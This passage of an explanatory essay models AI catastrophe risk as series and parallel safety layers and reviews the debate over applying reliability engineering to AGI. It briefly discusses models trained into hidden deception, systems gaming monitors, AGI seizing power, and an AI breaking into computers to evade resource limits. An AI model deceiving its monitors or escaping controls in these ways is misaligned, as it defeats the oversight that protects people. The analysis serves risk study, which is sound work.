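| Biological weapons | Parallel, with AI developers and DNA firms in series inside their layers | Bring the weakest firms up to the standard of the careful ones | Attackers can find and use the weakest firm |
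| Seven alignment techniques | Parallel | Add techniques that fail under unusual conditions | Two researchers judged the failure modes correctly |
| Separately written programs | Majority vote | Measure how often versions fail together before relying on a vote | Other tasks resemble the one in the experiments |
| Attack and defence | Both | Raise the cost of the attacker's best starting point | Attackers know the defences and care about cost |

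In all eight cases, the value of improving one component depends on the others. Improving a component in series helps only when the others work, and improving one in parallel helps only when the others fail. This is why Elga and colleagues tend to favour working on the risk that humanity is least likely to survive, and why cutting a parallel layer's failure probability by one percentage point does the most good at the strongest layer.

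The separately written programs don't quite fit either structure. A vote among three programs needs two of them to be right, whereas a series system would need all three and a parallel system only one. If each program independently fails 10% of the time, the vote fails 2.8% of the time, compared with 27.1% for a series system and 0.1% for a parallel one. Azaiez and Bier excluded systems like this from their method for allocating defences, because a diagram of such a system has to show some components more than once.

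The evidence is best for narrow cases such as the programs and the laboratory trial. Advice about a ban on AI research or recovery from a global catastrophe depends mostly on judgement.

### Routes and layers in one calculation

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues left later researchers to work out how to divide money among several risks and several layers at once. They expected this to be straightforward given assumptions about how spending changes each probability.

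Suppose there are three independent routes to catastrophe, each with two independent layers, and every threat is certain to arise:

| | Failure probabilities of the two layers | Risk of catastrophe | Odds of catastrophe | Survival gained by halving one layer's failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 60% and 50% | 30% | 0.429 | 13.2 points |
| Route B | 50% and 20% | 10% | 0.111 | 3.4 points |
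| Route C | 20% and 10% | 2% | 0.020 | 0.6 points |

Humanity survives all three routes with probability 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.98, or 61.7%. The odds of catastrophe on a route are its risk divided by the chance of surviving it, so route A's are 30/70.

Halving either layer's failure probability on a route halves that route's risk, so the two layers are equally good choices. The choice of route matters much more. To see why, write q for a route's risk and S for the overall survival probability. Cutting one layer's failure probability by a fraction x raises the chance of surviving the route from 1 − q to 1 − q + xq and leaves the other routes unchanged. The gain in overall survival is therefore

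x × S × q / (1 − q)

Cutting any layer's failure probability by a small percentage raises the overall survival probability by the product of that percentage, the current survival probability and the route's odds of catastrophe. Cutting a layer's failure probability on route A by 1%, such as from 60% to 59.4%, adds 0.01 × 0.617 × 0.429, or about 0.26 percentage points. The formula is also exact for large cuts if only one layer changes.

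S is the same for every layer, so a planner can ignore it and rank projects by the route's odds of catastrophe, the proportional cut in the layer's failure probability and the cost. Halving a layer's failure probability on route A is worth 21 times as much as doing so on route C, so it is the better buy if it costs less than 21 times as much.

If the same money cuts any layer's failure probability by the same number of percentage points, the two layers on a route are no longer equally good choices. A one-point cut to route A's stronger layer adds 0.53 points to overall survival, while the same cut to its weaker layer adds 0.44. On route C, the gains are 0.13 points for the stronger layer and 0.06 for the weaker. The best choice here is the stronger layer on the most dangerous route.

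Priorities change as the work proceeds. Suppose every halving of a route's risk costs the same, and planners can buy part of a halving. They should spend the first 1.6 halvings on route A, to bring its risk down to route B's 10%. They should then divide the next 4.6 equally between A and B, to bring both down to 2%. They should start spending on route C only after that. If a halving always costs twice as much on A as on B, the best plan keeps A's odds of catastrophe twice as high as B's once both are receiving money.

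### Why dependence can help or hurt

Overall survival is 61.7% if all the failures are independent. Route A's layers fail 60% and 50% of the time, so they could fail together as often as 50% of the time, if the stronger layer fails only when the weaker one does. Overall survival would then drop to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98, or 44.1%. The layers must fail together at least 10% of the time, because 60% and 50% add up to 110%. At that minimum, overall survival would be 79.4%.

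Dung and Mai conclude that, other things being equal, people should develop and deploy potentially catastrophic AI more cautiously if safety techniques tend to fail together.

Overlap between routes, by contrast, raises the chance of survival. If routes B and C led to catastrophe only in cases where route A did too, that chance would rise from 61.7% to 70%.

A shared layer can create this kind of overlap. Suppose governments gain the power to shut down any data centre, and this power stops a catastrophe half of the time on each of the three routes. If it fails independently on each route, the three risks fall to 15%, 5% and 1%, and humanity survives with probability 79.9%. It might instead fail on every route at once, for example because officials are unwilling to use it. Humanity is then safe half of the time and has its original 61.7% chance of survival the other half, which averages 80.9%.

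The difference is much larger when the routes are more dangerous. With three routes that each carry a 60% risk, the same shared layer gives a 34.3% chance of survival if it fails separately for each route and 53.2% if it fails for all of them at once.

A shared layer still has to fail independently of the safeguards it backs up. If the power to shut down data centres fails whenever both of route A's other layers do, it adds no protection against route A. Overall survival is then only 67.6%, although the new layer still works half the time.

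One condition can link layers and routes at the same time. Suppose there are two routes with two layers each, and every layer fails 80% of the time during a race between AI developers and 20% of the time otherwise. If there is a 50% chance of a race, each layer fails half of the time on average:

| What the calculation includes | Risk on each route | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fails together | 25% | 56.3% |
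| A race weakens both layers on a route | 34% | 43.6% |
| A race also makes the two catastrophes coincide | 34% | 52.6% |

The last row is correct. Allowing for the link between layers but not the link between routes gives a worse estimate here than ignoring both. But when every route's risk is small, the link between routes hardly matters, while the link between layers can still multiply a risk many times. It is then more important to measure how often the layers on a route fail together.

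### Mistaking one structure for the other

A planner who misreads the structure can waste most of a budget. Suppose a company's monitoring software notices 20% of dangerous requests, and its staff stop 90% of those. These steps are in series, so together they stop 18% of dangerous requests. A manager who counts them as two independent layers would think they stop 92%.

Now suppose the company can afford to improve either step by five percentage points. The manager treats the steps as parallel layers, where improving the stronger one does the most good, and so chooses the staff. This raises the share of dangerous requests that the company stops from 18% to 19%, whereas improving the software would have raised it to 22.5%.

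The opposite mistake, treating parallel safeguards as if they were in series, can be just as wasteful. Suppose an AI model's refusals stop 20% of attackers and DNA screening independently stops 90%. Either safeguard is enough to stop an attacker, so 8% get through. A planner who thinks both have to work would put that figure at 82% and spend the money on refusals, the weaker safeguard. Raising refusals to 25% leaves 7.5% of attackers getting through, while raising screening to 95% leaves 4%.

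Mistaking a series system for a parallel one is usually more dangerous than the reverse, because it makes people think they are much safer than they are. The reverse mistake can make a route look hopeless to defend when one good safeguard already covers most of it. A drill can help reveal the true structure. If the company switches off one component and the others still stop a mock attack, that component is probably part of a parallel group.

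### The dispute over reliability engineering

Reliability engineers developed these ideas for machines, and people disagree about how well they suit AI. In 2021 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that AI researchers could make AI safe by adopting the best practices of other engineering professions, and that rejecting those practices was a very foolish mistake. In 2022 he called for a specification of how AI should behave in various applications, which he imagined would run to hundreds of pages and include acceptable error rates for each.

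In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes replies that this can't work for AGI in any form people now know how to carry out. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher and a former physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere.

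In his account, engineers on such projects know exactly what a device has to do and in what conditions. They have a model that predicts its performance from the properties of its parts, including how likely each part is to fail and what would happen if it did. They run many tests, mainly to compare detailed measurements with the model's predictions. A mismatch can reveal a danger that nobody had thought of, even if the device passes the test.

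The probe's sensor had to work the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere, because nobody could test it there beforehand. AGI systems will likewise have to behave well the first time they have a real opportunity to take power. Byrnes regards the engineers' methods as the bare minimum for such a task, even though nobody yet knows how to apply them to AGI.

Hendrycks, in *Safety Engineering*, is more positive, and thinks the management of airplanes and nuclear power plants offers general lessons for AI.

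### Missing failure data

The formulas need failure probabilities, which engineers usually estimate from records. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a former ExxonMobil engineer points out that industrial risk assessors often have decades of data and detailed models of what causes accidents. AI companies mainly have benchmarks, which measure what a model can do. The essay gives the engineer's personal views, and MIRI is a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

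Refinery engineers often need only rough numbers. They sort risks by how bad the outcome would be and by whether its yearly probability is nearer 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on. According to the engineer, the largest risk that a well-run US company routinely accepts from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person.

Superintelligent machines have no track record, so the engineer uses a 2023 survey of AI experts. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Even 5% spread evenly over fifty years is about 0.1% a year. That is ten times the probability that refineries accept for an outcome that kills one person, and extinction would kill billions.

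An opinion survey is a poor substitute for failure records, but this comparison doesn't need much precision. During the Manhattan Project, some scientists feared that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the chance was higher than three in a million. Even if the experts' 5% estimate were a hundred times too high, the risk would still be more than 150 times Compton's limit.

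Dividing a budget requires more accurate estimates. In the example with three routes, suppose each estimate of the odds of catastrophe could be three times too high or too low. Route A would still deserve priority over route C at equal cost, but route B might be more dangerous than A. Rough estimates can therefore rank routes whose risks are very different, but not routes with similar risks.

The engineer also wants AI companies to publish their "residual risk", the risk that remains after all their safeguards, and knows of no major company that has done so. The engineer roughly guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a massive investment in alignment research would cut it by another factor of 10. Starting from 5%, this would leave a risk of between 0.005% and 0.05%, which is still at least 16 times Compton's limit.

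Multiplying the two reductions treats the ban and the research as parallel layers. The result is right only if alignment research still cuts the risk tenfold when the ban has failed. A ban might fail because countries are racing to build superintelligence, and they might then ignore much of the research. If the research only halved the risk in that case, the total reduction would be a factor of 20 to 200 instead of 100 to 1,000.

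More data won't necessarily solve the problem. Engineers distinguish evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare in the boot. Training an AI system to pass tests for deception may turn evident failures into hidden ones, just as rewarding it for satisfying a monitor can. If two independent layers each appear to fail 1% of the time in tests but really fail 10% of the time, the chance that both fail is 1%, a hundred times the 0.01% estimated from the tests.

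### Unclear specifications

Reliability is the chance that something does what it is supposed to do, so measuring it requires deciding what that is. Byrnes's former colleagues could specify this for a sensor, which had to report a certain quantity at fixed intervals, within a set margin of error, in a known range of conditions.

Byrnes contrasts this with an AGI that founds and runs a company as successfully as Jeff Bezos ran Amazon. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have told him how to run a modern cloud computing business, because none existed. An AGI would be valuable because it could invent things in the same way, so nobody can write down in advance what it should do in every situation.

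Developers might specify only what the AGI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes thinks a capable system would find loopholes in any list of rules it followed to the letter. If developers could make it follow the spirit of the rules, a single instruction not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages of them. He suspects a useful specification would describe the system's motives instead of its actions, but doesn't know how to write one or test whether a system meets it.

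One commenter pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, and that these grow as the models improve. Another suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting certain kinds of hacking 99.99% of the time. Byrnes accepts that this may be possible, but compares it to testing a car only on a warm, dry indoor track. The car might be 99.99% reliable there and useless at high speed in cold rain. He thinks gradual progress doesn't remove this problem, because millions of AGI systems that can change the world will face conditions unlike those in any safe test.

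A commenter with experience of large computer systems was more hopeful about redundancy. If 99.9% of AI systems are aligned, the task is to build a reliable whole from unreliable parts, which engineers know something about. Whether this works depends on how the systems are combined. If three independent systems vote on each decision, a misaligned majority is very unlikely. But if one misaligned system could cause a catastrophe by itself, the systems are in series, and the chance that a thousand of them are all aligned is about 37%.

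Unclear requirements cause trouble in ordinary engineering too. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) divide safety engineering into eight steps, from describing the system's surroundings to making an overall case that it is safe. They report that no modern aircraft accident has been caused by software that failed to meet its safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements that didn't cover every hazard. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had dealt properly with the danger that a single sensor might fail.

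Extra layers don't help if engineers design them all to meet the same wrong requirements, which are then a common cause of failure.

Bloomfield and Rushby think most of the eight steps are hard to apply to AI. Engineers don't understand in detail how a trained model works, so they can't easily show that it meets a specification. Developers of general-purpose models also don't know where customers will use them, so the companies that build each application have to work out its hazards.

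Another commenter on Byrnes's post recommended methods from Nancy Leveson, who also helped run the 1986 programming experiment. Her approach starts from the outcomes to avoid and the conditions that make them possible. If lightning would destroy a device, for instance, engineers treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a state their design has to prevent. This is easier than specifying everything an AGI should do, but somebody still has to think of the dangerous conditions and find a way to prevent them.

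### What engineers can do without probabilities

Engineers can apply some safety rules without knowing failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the rule that no single fault in a civil aircraft may lead to a catastrophic failure. To apply it, engineers identify the possible faults and work out what each would cause, but they don't have to estimate how likely each one is. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, one software setting turned off both the filters and the logs that could have revealed misuse. An engineer looking for single faults could have questioned that design without knowing how often either safeguard failed.

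Passing this test doesn't make a system safe. Route A in the earlier example passes because both of its independent layers have to fail, but it still carries a 30% risk. A system with a single layer that fails once in a million cases would not pass. The test also covers only one fault at a time, and an intelligent attacker may cause several.

Engineers can also compensate for a component they don't fully understand by adding a "guard", a separate system they can verify more thoroughly. In a nuclear plant, protection systems keep pressure, temperature and other quantities within safe limits, so nobody has to measure everything that happens in the core. Troynikov, replying to Byrnes, suggests limiting the computing power, electricity or other measurable resources an AI system can use. Such limits don't require anyone to predict the system's plans, but they work only if they cover every source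 of those resources, including computers the system might break into. Somebody also has to decide how much is safe.

In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby complained that none of the company or government frameworks they had examined mentioned guards or similar ways to make up for a weak component. They compared the frameworks' reliance on testing and adjusting the AI model itself to a fox guarding a henhouse. This criticism is now partly out of date, since Google DeepMind's 2025 plan includes monitoring and restricted access. But new safeguards can also create hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a fire suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay, which engineers have to analyse for any dangers it adds.

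The former ExxonMobil engineer draws the stricter lesson that missing data is a reason to wait, because mature industries don't start an operation unless they can show that it is safe enough. By that standard, the engineer thinks companies should already have halted work on frontier AI. Byrnes likewise doubts that today's AI companies have the ability, culture or time to do the engineering that AGI requires.

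One commenter on Byrnes's post expected competition to prevent any serious slowdown. The developers are in series here, because waiting protects people only if everyone who could build a dangerous system waits. If there are ten such developers, and each independently has a 95% chance of waiting for good evidence of safety, the chance that all ten wait is about 60%.
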